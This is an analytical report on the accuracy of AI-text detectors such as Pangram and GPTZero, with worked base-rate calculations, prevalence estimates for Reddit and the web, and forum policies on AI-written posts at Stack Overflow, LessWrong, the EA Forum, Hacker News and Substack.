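Trained classifiers learn from examples, so a new chatbot with a different style can get past them until their developers retrain them. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on 5 March 2026. The next day, *Does Pangram work on GPT-5.4?* (Masrour, 2026), a post on Pangram's blog, reported that Pangram had flagged 1,135 of 1,141 GPT-5.4 samples (99.5%) as fully AI-generated without having trained on the model.

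Ren and colleagues got a very different result that month. They had GPT-5.4 rewrite scientific abstracts, and Pangram labelled only 34% of the results as AI-generated or AI-assisted, though it was nearly perfect on abstracts from older models. Its performance on GPT-5.4 rose sharply after the company released Pangram 3.3.2 on 18 May, more than ten weeks after GPT-5.4 came out.

Both results may be accurate. Masrour made the samples with Pangram's own system for generating AI text, which the company also uses to prepare training data. Ren and colleagues used a different prompt and tested only abstracts, and they suggest that this, or the length of the texts, may explain the gap. Forum comments differ from both sets, so neither figure measures how many GPT-5.4 comments Pangram was missing that spring.

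Pangram's own announcements are evidence of the lag. In February, Thai wrote that users had reported that the detector had missed text from Claude Opus 4.6, and that the company had added that model's output to the training data. In May, Pangram acknowledged that in recent weeks it had labelled some text from the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models as human. It reported a threefold improvement on GPT-5.5 Pro and a more than fourfold one on Claude Opus 4.7.

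The same problem appeared in the small classifiers that Ren and colleagues trained. One trained on text from Llama 3.3 caught 55% of the AI text from gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model. To fix this, they let the detector keep learning from the unlabelled texts that people submit to it. Texts from the same new model resemble one another, so they can stand out as a group before anyone has labelled any of them. In tests on abstracts and a public benchmark, this worked about as well as training on labelled text from the new model. A forum would need a steady supply of similar posts for it to work.

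GPTZero's *Product Comparison* advertises a catch rate above 99% on GPT-6.1, Gemini 4 and Claude Opus 5.5. The GPT-5.4 episode is a reason for moderators to read such figures as results on the company's own test texts. A "Human" verdict is also weaker evidence in the first weeks after a major release, when many users are trying the new model.

### Rewriting tools

Test results differ most for text rewritten by humanizers. Pangram Labs reports that Pangram 4 catches 98.8% of text from 13 common humanizers, according to The Decoder, and Rajendhran and colleagues measured about 95% on a public benchmark. But *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) found that Pangram missed more than 96% of AI-generated abstracts after a commercial tool had rewritten them. Catch rates depend heavily on the humanizer and the detector version, both of which change every few months.

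## What an error rate means across a whole forum

A forum may check thousands of comments a day, so even a low false positive rate can produce many wrong accusations. The share of a detector's flags that are wrong depends on its false positive rate, its catch rate (the share of AI-written comments it flags) and the forum's base rate (the share of comments that are AI-written). If the detector's two rates are known, the base rate can be estimated from the share of comments it flags.

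### How many flags are wrong

Let b be the base rate, t the catch rate and f the false positive rate. For every comment posted, the detector produces on average bt correct flags and (1 − b)f wrong ones, so

precision = bt / (bt + (1 − b)f)

If 3% of a forum's 100,000 comments are AI-written, a detector that catches 90% of AI comments will flag 2,700 of the 3,000. At a 1% false positive rate, it will also flag 970 of the 97,000 human comments, so 26% of its 3,670 flags will be wrong. At 0.1%, 97 of 2,797 flags will be wrong (3.5%), and at 0.01%, about 10 of 2,710 (0.4%).

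The share of flags that are wrong depends as much on the base rate, meaning the share of posts that are AI-generated, as on the detector. The table shows what share of flags would be wrong on three forums using the same detector, again with a catch rate of 90%.

| AI-written share of comments | False positive rate 1% | False positive rate 0.1% | False positive rate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 69% | 18% | 2.2% |
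| 3% | 26% | 3.5% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 4.3% | 0.4% | 0.04% |

A strict ban on AI text can make a detector's flags less reliable. If the ban works and the share of AI-written posts falls from 3% to 0.5%, the detector wrongly flags about as many posts as before but correctly flags fewer.

A low catch rate can also make most flags wrong. On Reddit comments, the scores Ibrahim and Zaki measured imply that Fast-DetectGPT, a predictability test, would catch about 8% of GPT-4o's comments at a 1% false positive rate. If 3% of 100,000 comments were AI-generated, the test would flag 240 correctly and 970 wrongly, so 80% of flags would be wrong. For GLM-5.2, whose comments the test catches about 1% of the time, 97% would be wrong, the same as if the moderators had picked comments at random.

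Moderators rarely know what share of comments are AI-generated, but they know what share the detector flags. A detector with a false positive rate of f wrongly flags at most a share f of all comments, so if it flags a share q, at most f / q of its flags are wrong. If a detector with a 1% false positive rate flags 4% of comments, at most a quarter of its flags are wrong. If a detector with a 0.1% rate flags 0.5%, at most a fifth are.

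### One member with 500 comments

Precision describes a forum's flags as a whole, and an active member faces a different risk. If each human comment has the same chance f of a false flag, and errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag in n comments is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

At a false positive rate of 0.1%, a member who wrote 500 comments without AI has a 39% chance (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰) of getting at least one false flag. The chance is 5% at a rate of 0.01% and over 99% at a rate of 1%. A moderator who scanned the full histories of 1,000 such members at the 0.1% rate would find at least one false flag for about 390 of them, so one flag in a long history is weak evidence of AI use.

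Several flags look like much stronger evidence than one. If the detector's errors were independent, only about one member in 5,800 would get five or more false flags in 500 comments, so a moderator might conclude that anyone with five flags uses a chatbot.

That conclusion may not hold if the detector's errors depend on a person's writing style. Suppose the 0.1% average comes entirely from 1% of members, and the detector wrongly flags 10% of what each of them writes. Out of 1,000 members, 10 would have false flags instead of 390, but each of the 10 would have about 50, which looks like habitual AI use. Scanning more of their comments would add to the apparent evidence against them. They could not clear themselves by submitting other things they had written, since the detector would flag some of those too.

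Averaging an account's scores, which works well for finding AI-run accounts, has the same weakness. It cancels out random variation between comments but not a constant feature of someone's style. If the account is old enough, a moderator can run the detector on comments the member posted before ChatGPT's release. If it flags those about as often as recent ones, the member's style is the more likely explanation.

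Little evidence exists on how strongly detectors' errors cluster among particular forum users. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) ran a free OpenAI detector, trained to recognise GPT-2's output, on 59,947 Reddit posts. The detector flagged 1.9% of posts by users who were probably autistic and 1.5% of posts from Reddit in general. At those rates, 500 posts would get nine or ten flags in the first group and seven or eight in the second. Some of the posts may have been AI-generated, and the detector is much older than Pangram. Even though the gap between the group averages is small, the detector could flag a few people in either group far more often than the rest.

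### Estimating how much of a forum is AI-written

The share of comments that a detector flags is not the share that are AI-written, because it includes false positives and leaves out misses. If p is the AI-written share, the detector flags t of that share and f of the rest:

q = pt + (1 − p)f

Solving for p gives

p = (q − f) / (t − f)

Suppose a detector that catches 90% of AI text flags 4% of a forum's comments. If its false positive rate is 1%, the estimated share of AI comments is (0.04 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01), or 3.4%. If the rate is 3%, the estimate falls by two thirds, to 1.1%. A negative estimate means that the assumed false positive rate is too high for that text.

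Researchers also use this formula to correct for the mistakes of language models that grade other models' answers. It appears in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, named after a 1978 paper. *AuAu* (2026), which tests whether language models lean towards authoritarianism, uses it under the name "adjusted count method".

The estimate becomes unstable when the catch rate is close to the false positive rate, because the formula divides by the small difference between them. For example, Fast-DetectGPT catches 8% of GPT-4o's comments, with a false positive rate of 1%. If it flags 1.5% of a forum's comments, the estimate is 0.5 / 7, or about 7%. If the false positive rate is really 1.5%, the estimate should be zero. With a 90% catch rate, the same half-point error would move the estimate by only about 0.6 points.

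An inflated catch rate makes the estimate of AI text too low. Visokay and colleagues excluded test texts that resembled a detector's training data, which lowered the free Pangram model's catch rate on fully AI-generated English text from 90% to 73%. Including those texts would have made their estimate of AI text on the web roughly 20% too low. A forum that puts a company's advertised catch rate into the formula risks the same error.

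The false positive rate also has to be estimated on text similar to the text being measured. Visokay and colleagues estimated it separately by language, page length, type of site and how central the site is in the web's link network, and allowed it to change after 2021. A forum could do a simpler version by running the detector separately on old posts and replies, grouped by length, then applying the formula to each group.

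### Reddit from 2022 to 2024

In their study of 51 large Reddit communities, La Cava and colleagues flagged a long comment only if Fast-DetectGPT gave it at least a 0.99 probability of being AI-generated. The monthly share of flagged comments peaked at 8.5% in r/teenagers in February 2023, and at 7.7% in r/malefashionadvice and 6.3% in r/askscience in July 2023. It never exceeded 1.3% in r/politics. They also cite an earlier study by Zhen Sun and others, which used a trained classifier to estimate that about 2.5% of 982,000 Reddit posts from January 2022 to July 2024 were AI-generated.

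La Cava and colleagues did not correct their shares for detector errors, and they make no claim about the exact amount of AI text on Reddit. Lowering the threshold from 0.99 to 0.95 doubled their estimate. The extra flagged comments could be AI text that the stricter threshold missed or human text that the looser one flagged by mistake, and the totals alone are not enough to tell how many are of each kind.

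Suppose the strict setting catches half of AI comments. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, the corrected peak is 12.5% for r/askscience and 2.4% for r/politics. With a rate of 1%, r/askscience falls only to 10.9%, while r/politics falls to 0.6%. r/askscience has the higher peak at either rate, but the estimate for a community with little AI text depends almost entirely on a false positive rate that nobody has measured there.

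The data include 11 months from before ChatGPT, which could supply that error rate. The detector flagged some r/teenagers comments from those months. La Cava and colleagues read some of them, found missing punctuation and very repetitive text, and attributed them to older text-generating software. But teenagers typing the same phrase over and over could also produce text like that. If teenagers wrote the comments, the flags are false positives and the 8.5% peak is too high. In most other communities, flags rose only from November 2022, which suggests that much of the later increase is real.

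The flags were concentrated among a few users. Even at the peak, an average of only about 2% of users had any flagged comments, and the detector flagged between 10% and 40% of what those users wrote. A small group pasting in chatbot replies would produce this pattern, but so would a small group whose ordinary style triggers the detector. Comparing the same accounts before and after ChatGPT's release would help distinguish these explanations.

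Ibrahim and Zaki estimated only how much the share of AI posts changed in one group of communities relative to another. They declined to give an overall figure for Reddit, which would require their test texts from four models to represent all the AI text on the site. Such estimates also leave out short comments. Only 44% of recent comments in the advice communities, and 27% in the hobby communities, met their 200-character minimum.

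### What users of Pangram's browser extension saw in 2026

More recent figures come from Pangram's Chrome extension, which checks posts as people scroll past them. The marketing news site PPC Land reported in July 2026 that the company had analysed 1,002,627 posts of at least 50 words, seen by users who had agreed to share their results. The table, from The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long-form AI slop*, shows the share of posts that Pangram 3.3 labelled fully AI-generated between April and June.

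| Platform | 50 to 250 words | Over 250 words |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 30% | 41% |
| Medium | 28% | 31% |
| X | 9% | 29% |
| Substack | 12% | 10% |
| Reddit | 3% | 13% |

Longer posts were more likely to be AI-generated everywhere except Substack. Part of the difference may come from the detector, which probably misses less AI text in long posts. People also have less reason to ask a chatbot for a two-line reply.

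Reddit had the lowest overall share of AI text, 4.4%, but that average combines posts and replies. Replies made up 72% of the Reddit items, and Pangram labelled 98.1% of them human. Among the posts that start a thread, 11.6% were AI. Length does not explain this gap, since thread-starting posts were still 5.25 times as likely to be AI-generated as replies of similar length. If the users had seen equal numbers of posts and replies, Reddit's overall share would have been nearly 7%. An overall figure for AI text on Reddit is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the mix of posts and replies.

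The company reports a false positive rate of 0.01% for Pangram 3.3, which would mean that at most 0.5% of the flagged Reddit replies are errors. But replies are short, and in the University of Chicago audit Pangram wrongly flagged 0.5% of Amazon reviews averaging 80 words. If that rate holds for Reddit replies, up to 26% of flagged replies are errors, compared with up to 4% of flagged posts. After correcting for these errors and assuming Pangram catches 90% of AI text, about 1.6% of replies and 12.4% of posts would be AI-generated. If Pangram catches only half of AI replies, their share would be 2.8%. Under all of these assumptions, posts are still far more likely than replies to be AI-generated.

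The sample is also self-selected. Max Spero, Pangram's chief executive, told 404 Media that the results are probably a "lower bound", because people who install an AI detector are more likely to block or mute accounts that post AI text (*LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests*). The results could also be too high, because people may install the extension when their feeds are full of AI text, or may follow technology topics where it is common. 404 Media disclosed that Pangram had previously advertised with it.

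The share of AI text people see also differs from the share people post, because moderators remove some of it before anyone sees it and recommendation systems promote some posts over others. The 13.8% average across all five platforms depends partly on the users' browsing habits, since LinkedIn supplied about a third of the posts and 62% of the AI ones. People who spend less time on LinkedIn would see a smaller share of AI posts.

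### Pew's sample of the web

Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 snapshots of the web for the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* The free Pangram model flagged 10% of the pages from July 2026. It flagged 35% of pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release, but only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date, and Pew notes that these are not a random subset of the web.

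The snapshots start in January 2021, so the study can estimate the false positive rate from the early pages. The model flagged about 1.1% of .com pages in 2021 and 2022, and 9.4% in the first half of 2026. If the model catches 90% of AI-generated pages, the corrected 2026 figure is almost unchanged at 9.3%, because the misses roughly balance the false positives. For .edu pages, the model flagged about 0.5% in the early years and 1.0%, only about 16 pages, in 2026. The corrected 2026 figure is about 0.6%, so around half of that year's flags on university pages are probably errors.

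Visokay and colleagues used the same archive and the same free model but reached a much higher figure, estimating that 33% of English-only pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. With a 1% false positive rate, detector errors alone could explain the gap only if Pew's version of the test caught about 28% of AI pages. Other differences in method probably explain much of it. Visokay and colleagues extracted the main text of each page and left out pages with fewer than 500 characters, while Pew scored the body text of every page it sampled. The two teams also set different thresholds. A prevalence figure for a forum will depend on similar decisions, such as whether to count one-line replies.

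### How often two detectors disagree

A moderator who doubts a detector's verdict may try a second detector. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), whose team included four Pangram employees, compared Pangram with GPTZero. They ran GPTZero on 500 news articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated and 500 that it had labelled human, counting GPTZero's "mixed" verdicts as AI.

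| | GPTZero: human | GPTZero: AI or mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram: human | 490 | 10 |
| Pangram: AI | 108 | 392 |

The detectors agreed on 882 articles, or 88.2%. Cohen's kappa was 0.764, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But the sample was half AI by design, whereas Pangram labelled 5.2% of all the newspaper articles in the study AI-generated, 4.0% mixed and 90.9% human.

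If the results are rescaled to those shares, Pangram would label about 5,240 of 100,000 newspaper articles AI-generated, and GPTZero would agree on about 4,110 of them. GPTZero would also flag about 1,820 of the 90,850 articles that Pangram labelled human, though that figure is rough because it is based on 10 articles in the test. Excluding the mixed articles, the detectors would agree on 97% of articles, but on only 58% of those that at least one of them flagged.

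Pew's comparison shows the same effect. The free Pangram model and the commercial Pangram 3.3 agreed on 96% of 62,370 web pages, but their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.61. Most pages are human-written, so two detectors flagging pages at random at the same rates as these two would still have agreed on about 90% of them. High overall agreement is therefore poor evidence that two detectors will agree about a particular suspicious post.

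Most of the 108 articles that only Pangram flagged were probably AI-generated and missed by GPTZero. If all 108 were human-written, Pangram would have wrongly flagged about 1.2% of human news articles. That is 15 times the 0.08% that the Chicago audit found for news, although that audit included only 300 news articles. If the same pattern holds for forum posts, a forum that acted only when both detectors agreed would let through about a fifth of the posts it would catch using Pangram alone.

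## What forums do with a detector's verdict

A forum can respond to a detector's verdict by deleting the post, labelling it, showing the verdict to readers who ask for it, or ignoring it. A wrong flag does more harm when the forum deletes posts than when it labels them, so a detector may be accurate enough for a forum that labels posts but not for one that deletes them. Stack Overflow's moderators went on strike over this choice early on, when detectors were much worse than they are now.

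### Stack Overflow's ban and the 2023 strike

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, is the largest of the 173 sites in the Stack Exchange network. Users answer questions to earn reputation points, which unlock privileges, and they elect volunteer moderators. *AI Didn't Start the Fire* (Wu, Ajmani and colleagues, 2025) describes how, after ChatGPT's release, many newcomers tried to collect points quickly by posting chatbot answers they had barely checked. On 5 December 2022 the site announced a temporary ban on chatbot answers, which is still in force. Stack Overflow's *Policy* (2026) forbids users from copying a chatbot's answer or using a chatbot to reword their own.

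On 29 May 2023 the company that runs the Stack Exchange network privately told moderators to stop suspending users for posting AI-generated text. It published the full instruction two months later (Stack Exchange, 2023). Staff had run detectors on posts from before ChatGPT's release, and the detectors wrongly flagged 32% of them (±6 points). Counting a post as AI-generated when either of two detectors flagged it raised this rate to about 50%. Requiring detectors to agree lowered it to about 12%, which the company still considered too high. If two detectors each wrongly flagged 32% of posts and their errors were unrelated, the rates would be 54% (1 − 0.68²) and 10% (0.32²).

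The company also wrote that half of the posts flagged by either detector could be human-written, confusing the false positive rate with the share of flags that are wrong. With a 50% false positive rate, more than half of the flags would be wrong if fewer than a third of all posts were AI-written, even if the detectors caught every AI post.

The company's other concern was bias. Users in Pakistan received 3.6 times as many suspensions for AI use as their share of activity would predict, users in India 1.75 times as many, and users in the United States 0.6 times as many. The company blamed detectors that mistake second-language English for AI text. A commenter pointed out that the figures would look the same if people in some countries used ChatGPT more. The company did not report running the detectors on old posts from each country, which would have helped to separate the two explanations.

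Under the instruction, moderators could act on suspected AI use only if the user admitted it, and the company forbade them to press for an admission. Obviously pasted phrases, such as a mention of ChatGPT's knowledge cutoff date, counted as an admission. Moderators could still suspend someone for posting many poor answers if they gave quality as the reason. The instruction made false accusations of AI use very unlikely, but it let through almost any AI answer whose author had deleted the giveaway phrases.

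Moderators objected that they had relied mainly on rules of thumb, not detectors, according to Wu and colleagues, who analysed 2,070 messages from the network's policy site and interviewed 14 users, moderators and staff. The company distrusted those rules too, because it thought people had developed them partly from the results of unreliable detectors. Neither side appears to have published error rates for the moderators' judgement.

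The day after the private instruction, the company posted a shorter public version that asked moderators to apply a "very strict standard of evidence", as IT Brew reported in *Stack Overflow moderators strike after being told to let the ChatGPT flow* (2023). Moderators went on strike on 5 June, and many users joined by no longer asking, answering or voting. Spam and unreviewed posts piled up quickly. Wu and colleagues trace the strike to years of the company making decisions without consulting its volunteers. One former moderator told them that the same AI problem would probably not have caused a strike in 2015.

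In August 2023 Stack Exchange withdrew the instruction and apologised to moderators who felt it had accused them of racism. Under the interim policy that replaced it, moderators could act on one "strong" heuristic or several "weak" ones. They had to be able to supply evidence for a decision if staff asked, but didn't have to file it each time. At the moderators' request, the company kept the heuristics secret so that people could not learn to avoid them. As a result, suspended users could not check which heuristics had counted against them and had to trust staff to do so.

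The company also agreed to show a warning about the ban to anyone who pastes text into the answer box. This requires no detector and accuses nobody, but it stops only people willing to follow the rule.

### What happens to a post today

The table shows how five sites now judge whether a post is AI-generated, and what happens to someone when a site wrongly flags a post they wrote unaided.

| Site | Who or what judges the post | Effect of a wrong flag |
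|---|---|---|
| LessWrong | Pangram, with exceptions by moderators | The site rejects the post |
| EA Forum | Pangram, with disputes going to moderators | The post carries an "AI-written" label |
| Hacker News | Other users, who can flag it | The writer may lose the comment |
| Reddit | Each community's volunteer moderators | The writer may lose the post |
| Substack | Pangram, when a reader asks for a scan | The reader thinks the writer used AI |

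LessWrong, a forum known for long essays on reasoning and AI, first tried to regulate how much effort members put into AI-assisted posts. Its 2025 policy barred first-time writers from posting any AI text. Established members could use AI as a writing assistant if they verified everything, avoided the typical chatbot style and spent at least one minute per 50 words. Moderators could not check how long anyone had spent. They said the style rule amounted to a ban on AI text, and that they enforced it fairly consistently on new members but very inconsistently on established ones.

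LessWrong's 2026 policy requires authors to put AI text in a marked block that names the model. This covers text that a model wrote, even if a person then edited it, and text that a person wrote but a model substantially edited. Code, human text that a model only lightly edited, and human prose based on AI research can stay outside the blocks. The site automatically rejects posts that score above a threshold on its detector, now including posts by established members. The moderators announced that they would lower the threshold, even though this would cause more wrong rejections. They did not publish the threshold or an expected false positive rate.

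The written rule and the detector sometimes give different results. Neel Nanda, an AI researcher who posts there, dictates a rough draft, has Google's Gemini turn it into prose using samples of earlier writing, and edits the result. Nanda feared having to mark several popular posts as AI text. The moderators replied that cleaning up a dictated draft was fine and that those posts scored 0.0 on the detector. Authors can also message the moderators before publishing to ask for permission to leave out the blocks.

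The EA Forum, where members of the effective altruism movement discuss how to do the most good, used to ask authors to disclose AI writing at the top of a post. EA Forum (2026) reports that this failed in two ways. Some people added notices when they had used AI only for research or not at all. Others posted low-effort AI text with a notice claiming they had edited it substantially.

Moderators were already using Pangram to settle such cases and judged it "remarkably accurate", though they could seldom know for certain how someone had written a post. On 3 July 2026 the forum replaced self-disclosure with automatic labels based on Pangram's score. The four bands are no label, "Partly AI-written", "Mostly AI-written" and "~Entirely AI Written".

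The moderators set the boundaries so that some posts with a little AI text get no label. If the first boundary were 20%, for example, a human-written post that Pangram scored at 12% would stay unlabelled. Bands protect authors from small errors like this, but a human-written post that Pangram scores at 100% still gets the strongest label. Short posts usually score close to 0% or 100%, so the bands mainly help people who write longer posts.

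Authors can see the label before publishing by saving a draft and waiting a few seconds. This lets authors whom Pangram has wrongly flagged contact the moderators first, but it also lets someone disguise AI text by revising it until the label disappears. Authors who disagree with a label can email the moderators or report their own post with an explanation.

Hacker News, a discussion site for technology news, forbids comments that AI has generated or edited, because "HN is for conversation between humans". A user quoted the rule in a May 2026 thread started by shantnutiwari, *How do we handle the rise of low quality "This is LLM" comments?* The site's guidelines tell users to flag bad comments instead of replying to them. When one person in the thread suggested adding an AI detector, another called detection "basically witchcraft" in all but the most obvious cases. Enforcement therefore depends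 on what users notice, and they are unlikely to notice that a chatbot has polished a short comment.

On Reddit, volunteer moderators set and enforce each community's rules. For *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing*, Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman (2023) interviewed some of them about AI content. The paper notes that people are poor at telling AI text from human text and rely on flawed heuristics to do it. Its title suggests that moderators know they miss many AI posts.

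Boran (2026), in *Forget AI slop. We're entering our generative smog era*, describes interviews by Cornell researchers with 15 moderators who oversee more than 100 communities. The moderators worried about falling quality, damage to relations between members, and rules they could not enforce at scale. In April 2026, r/programming's moderators temporarily banned all posts about language models, including those written by people. This is much easier to enforce than a ban on AI-written posts, because moderators can see a post's topic but usually cannot tell whether AI wrote it.

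Some small forums use a general-purpose language model as a first filter. In a discussion titled *Forums that forbid AI content… How's it going?*, one administrator described an agent based on GPT-5.5 that checks new members' topics. When it flags a topic, it sends the member a polite explanation with links to the guidelines and advice on taking part. Moderators can release the topic if the flag was a mistake. The administrator called the agent very accurate but gave no error rate.

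Substack added the AI detector Pangram in the summer of 2026 so readers can scan posts themselves. Substack's cofounder Chris Best argued that readers who have to wonder whether writing is real lose trust in authors, including those who use AI thoughtfully (CJR, *Pangram Dreams of a Slop-Free Future*, 2026). Critics replied that writers were now "guilty until proven human".

Substack doesn't remove posts based on its scans, but readers can check a writer's whole archive. At a false positive rate of 0.01%, about 3% of writers with 300 human-written posts would have at least one wrongly flagged post that readers could cite as proof of AI use.

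### Arguments for removing, labelling or leaving AI text

The strongest practical argument for removing AI text is that it takes little effort to write but as much effort to read as any other text. The EA Forum's moderators say many AI posts look worth reading but turn out to contain a couple of bullet points' worth of ideas plus padding. Readers can vote such a post down, but only after spending time on it. On Stack Overflow, wrong answers also mislead people who later find them through a search engine.

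LessWrong's moderators also argue that readers take a sentence such as "I was surprised by this result" as evidence about the author's experience, so the sentence is false if a model made up the surprise. Readers likewise take a confident claim as a sign that the author is sure, but the author may not have written the sentence and may not be sure. Nanda proposed letting authors declare that they stand behind every claim as if they had written it. The moderators answered that authors, including experienced ones, often misjudge whether this is true of their own posts.

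The testimony argument supports separating AI text from the author's own words. Forums can do this by labeling AI text rather than deleting it, which lets readers decide whether to keep reading. The EA Forum describes its approach as a "liberal" compromise between banning AI text and relying entirely on votes.

A label can still work as a penalty. Nanda expected readers to see a marked block as a sign of low-quality text, and some LessWrong readers said they skip such blocks. A label can also be too subtle. LessWrong's announcement included a demonstration block written by Claude, set apart mainly by its typeface, and several readers did not realise the whole block was AI text.

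People also disagree about whether wording is the right thing to label. One commenter on the EA Forum argued that a post in the author's own words can repeat an AI's research mistakes, while a post drafted by AI can be sound if the author has checked it carefully. Another replied that readers can judge an argument by reading it, but cannot tell who wrote the words unless someone says so. Detectors such as Pangram suit the second view because they classify wording and do not check research.

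The argument for leaving AI text alone is that forums already have ways to deal with bad posts. Stack Exchange took roughly this position in 2023, when it told moderators to suspend people for poor answers and not for using AI. In the Hacker News thread, one user argued that only quality matters. Another replied that if that were true and models could write better comments than people, the site might as well close all its accounts and let models hold the discussions.

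Removal does the most harm when the detector is wrong. In *A letter to the Editor*, a new LessWrong member who signs as Richard argues that the site's filter reverses the legal principle that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Richard thinks the filter will catch people who write careful, structured prose, the kind of writing the site wants.

As evidence, Richard says that QuillBot and GPTZero scored three papers written without AI at 55% to 70%. LessWrong uses a different detector, Pangram, which has made far fewer mistakes in most tests. The principle can still guide the choice of threshold. A forum that accepts it would lower the threshold only if doing so caught at least ten more AI posts for each additional human post it wrongly rejected.

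### Members writing in a second language

Rules on AI editing matter most to people who write in a second language, because they gain the most from such editing. One LessWrong member reported that they wrote a comment from personal experience and asked a model to check the grammar and phrasing, and that the comment was then removed as AI-generated. The member argued that other people's good ideas are rejected because their corrected English sounds like a chatbot's, while native speakers can post weak ideas in natural English.

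Forums have different rules on using AI to edit posts. The EA Forum's guidance recommends using a model to correct grammar and accepts a full redraft if the author mentions it. LessWrong now allows light editing, which its moderators describe as changes to a relatively small number of individual sentences. Rewriting several sentences in a row counts as heavy editing. Hacker News bans all AI editing of comments, and Stack Overflow bans AI rewording.

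A forum that allows proofreading may find that its detector flags proofread posts, since Pangram 4 flagged more than half of the lightly corrected essays that Rajendhran and colleagues tested. The forum could act only on text that Pangram labels "AI-generated" and ignore text that it labels "AI-assisted". This would probably protect many people who had only corrected their grammar, but it would also let through some posts that a chatbot had reworked more heavily. It would not help people who post AI translations, which are outside Pangram 4.1's scope.

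### Appeals and overturned flags

None of these sites appears to have published how many authors dispute a detector's verdict or how many succeed, although the EA Forum and Substack both allow disputes. Stack Exchange said in 2023 that it would review suspensions of 90 days or more by hand and let shorter ones expire unless the user got in touch, but it does not seem to have reported how many it lifted.

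The closest figures cover Reddit moderation in general and do not separate out AI text. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) analysed 4.3 million moderation log entries from 24 communities over five years. Moderators disagreed with one another in about one case in seven, and almost half of those cases involved automated moderation. This suggests that moderators often reconsider automated decisions, though it does not show which moderator was right.

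Even with a published overturn rate, readers could learn little about how often a detector is wrong. Suppose a forum flags 1,000 posts, 50 of them wrongly. If 30 of the 50 wrongly flagged authors and 95 of the 950 who used AI appeal, the moderators receive 125 denials that may all sound alike. Although only 5% of the flags were wrong, the moderators would overturn 12.5% if they accepted every denial and none if they demanded proof that nobody could supply.

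Draft histories could make appeals easier to judge. LessWrong's new editor saves versions of a post as the author works on it, so an author could point to versions in which the text grew and changed over an hour, which is better evidence than a denial. But someone could cheat by typing out a chatbot's text slowly, and people who draft elsewhere would have no such record.

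## Readers as detectors, and accusations between users

Hacker News relies on its users to notice AI text, and Reddit relies on volunteer moderators. Most people do little better than guessing when they try to spot it. People who use chatbots heavily for their own writing can be very good at it, although the main evidence comes from tests on magazine and newspaper articles, not forum comments.

### Untrained readers

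*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 in which people tried to tell AI-generated text, images or voices from human ones. Of 24 accuracy estimates for text, only two were clearly above 50%, the rate expected from guessing. This count somewhat understates readers' ability, because Ramos based the margins of error on the number of readers and ignored how many texts each one judged. For example, two people who rated applications to a physical therapy programme recognised AI-written statements with 97% and 99% accuracy. With only two readers, the margin of error extends down to about 33%, so their result does not count as clearly better than guessing.

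In one of the two successful studies, 21 women chatted with a partner who might have been a chatbot. Those warned of this judged correctly 85% of the time, and the others 52%. Forum users usually get no such warning.

Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025), in *The Collective Turing Test*, came closest to testing people on a real forum. They took Reddit threads from December 2023 and had GPT-4o or Llama 3 70B write a replacement for every comment, keeping the order of replies and the approximate length of each comment. They showed 203 people the real thread and the simulated one side by side and asked which was real. People chose correctly in 61% of 1,205 judgements: 66% when GPT-4o had written the simulated thread and 56% when Llama 3 had. Longer threads were not reliably easier to judge.

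Picking the real thread from a pair is easier than judging one thread alone. If readers' impressions follow a bell curve, someone who picks correctly 61% of the time would judge single threads correctly only about 58% of the time.

The researchers also asked people how they had decided, and analysed the answers of those who got at least 80% right. Of these answers, 82.5% mentioned style, such as comments that were too formal, too polite or too repetitive. Almost half mentioned content, such as commenters who agreed with everyone or had no personality. Length came up in 14%, often to say that the AI comments were too long, although the researchers had told the models to match the originals' word counts.

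In other tests, readers showed no ability to spot AI text. Radivojevic, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *Human Perception of LLM-generated Text Content in Social Media Environments*, asked 1,095 people to mark which replies in social media threads came from bots. The bots ran on models from 2023, and participants were right 42% of the time.

AI editing is also hard to notice. Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, showed 214 LinkedIn users a mix of posts written before 2020 and posts that Claude Sonnet 4.6 or a small Google model had refined. Participants' accuracy was 49%, and when unsure they tended to assume a person had written the post. Giving the models more detailed prompts made the editing easier to spot, even when the prompts told them not to sound like AI.

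Practice may help a little. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), readers rated human and AI-generated news almost identically, but their accuracy improved over the first 15 to 20 items.

### People who write with chatbots

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, found readers who were much better at detecting AI text. They hired nine native English speakers through the freelancing site Upwork to judge whether non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words were written by a person or a model. The human articles came from eight American publications, including the *New York Times* and *National Geographic*. A model wrote a counterpart to each one from the same title and subtitle.

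Four of the nine did not use chatbots for writing. On a set of 60 articles, they caught 57% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about 52% of the human ones, which is little better than guessing, yet their average confidence was 4 out of 5. The other five regularly used chatbots for tasks such as editing and copywriting. Without training or feedback, they caught 93% of the AI articles in the same set and wrongly flagged 3% to 4% of the human ones.

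These five then judged four more sets of 60 articles. The table shows the share of AI articles caught by a majority vote of the five, by the weakest reader in each set, and by two commercial detectors of the time.

| AI articles written by | Majority of five readers | Weakest single reader | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 87% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 80% | 100% | 97% |
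| GPT-4o, then paraphrased | 100% | 87% | 100% | 100% |
| o1-pro | 97% | 17% | 100% | 77% |
| o1-pro, told to avoid known signs of AI | 100% | 0% | 90% | 47% |

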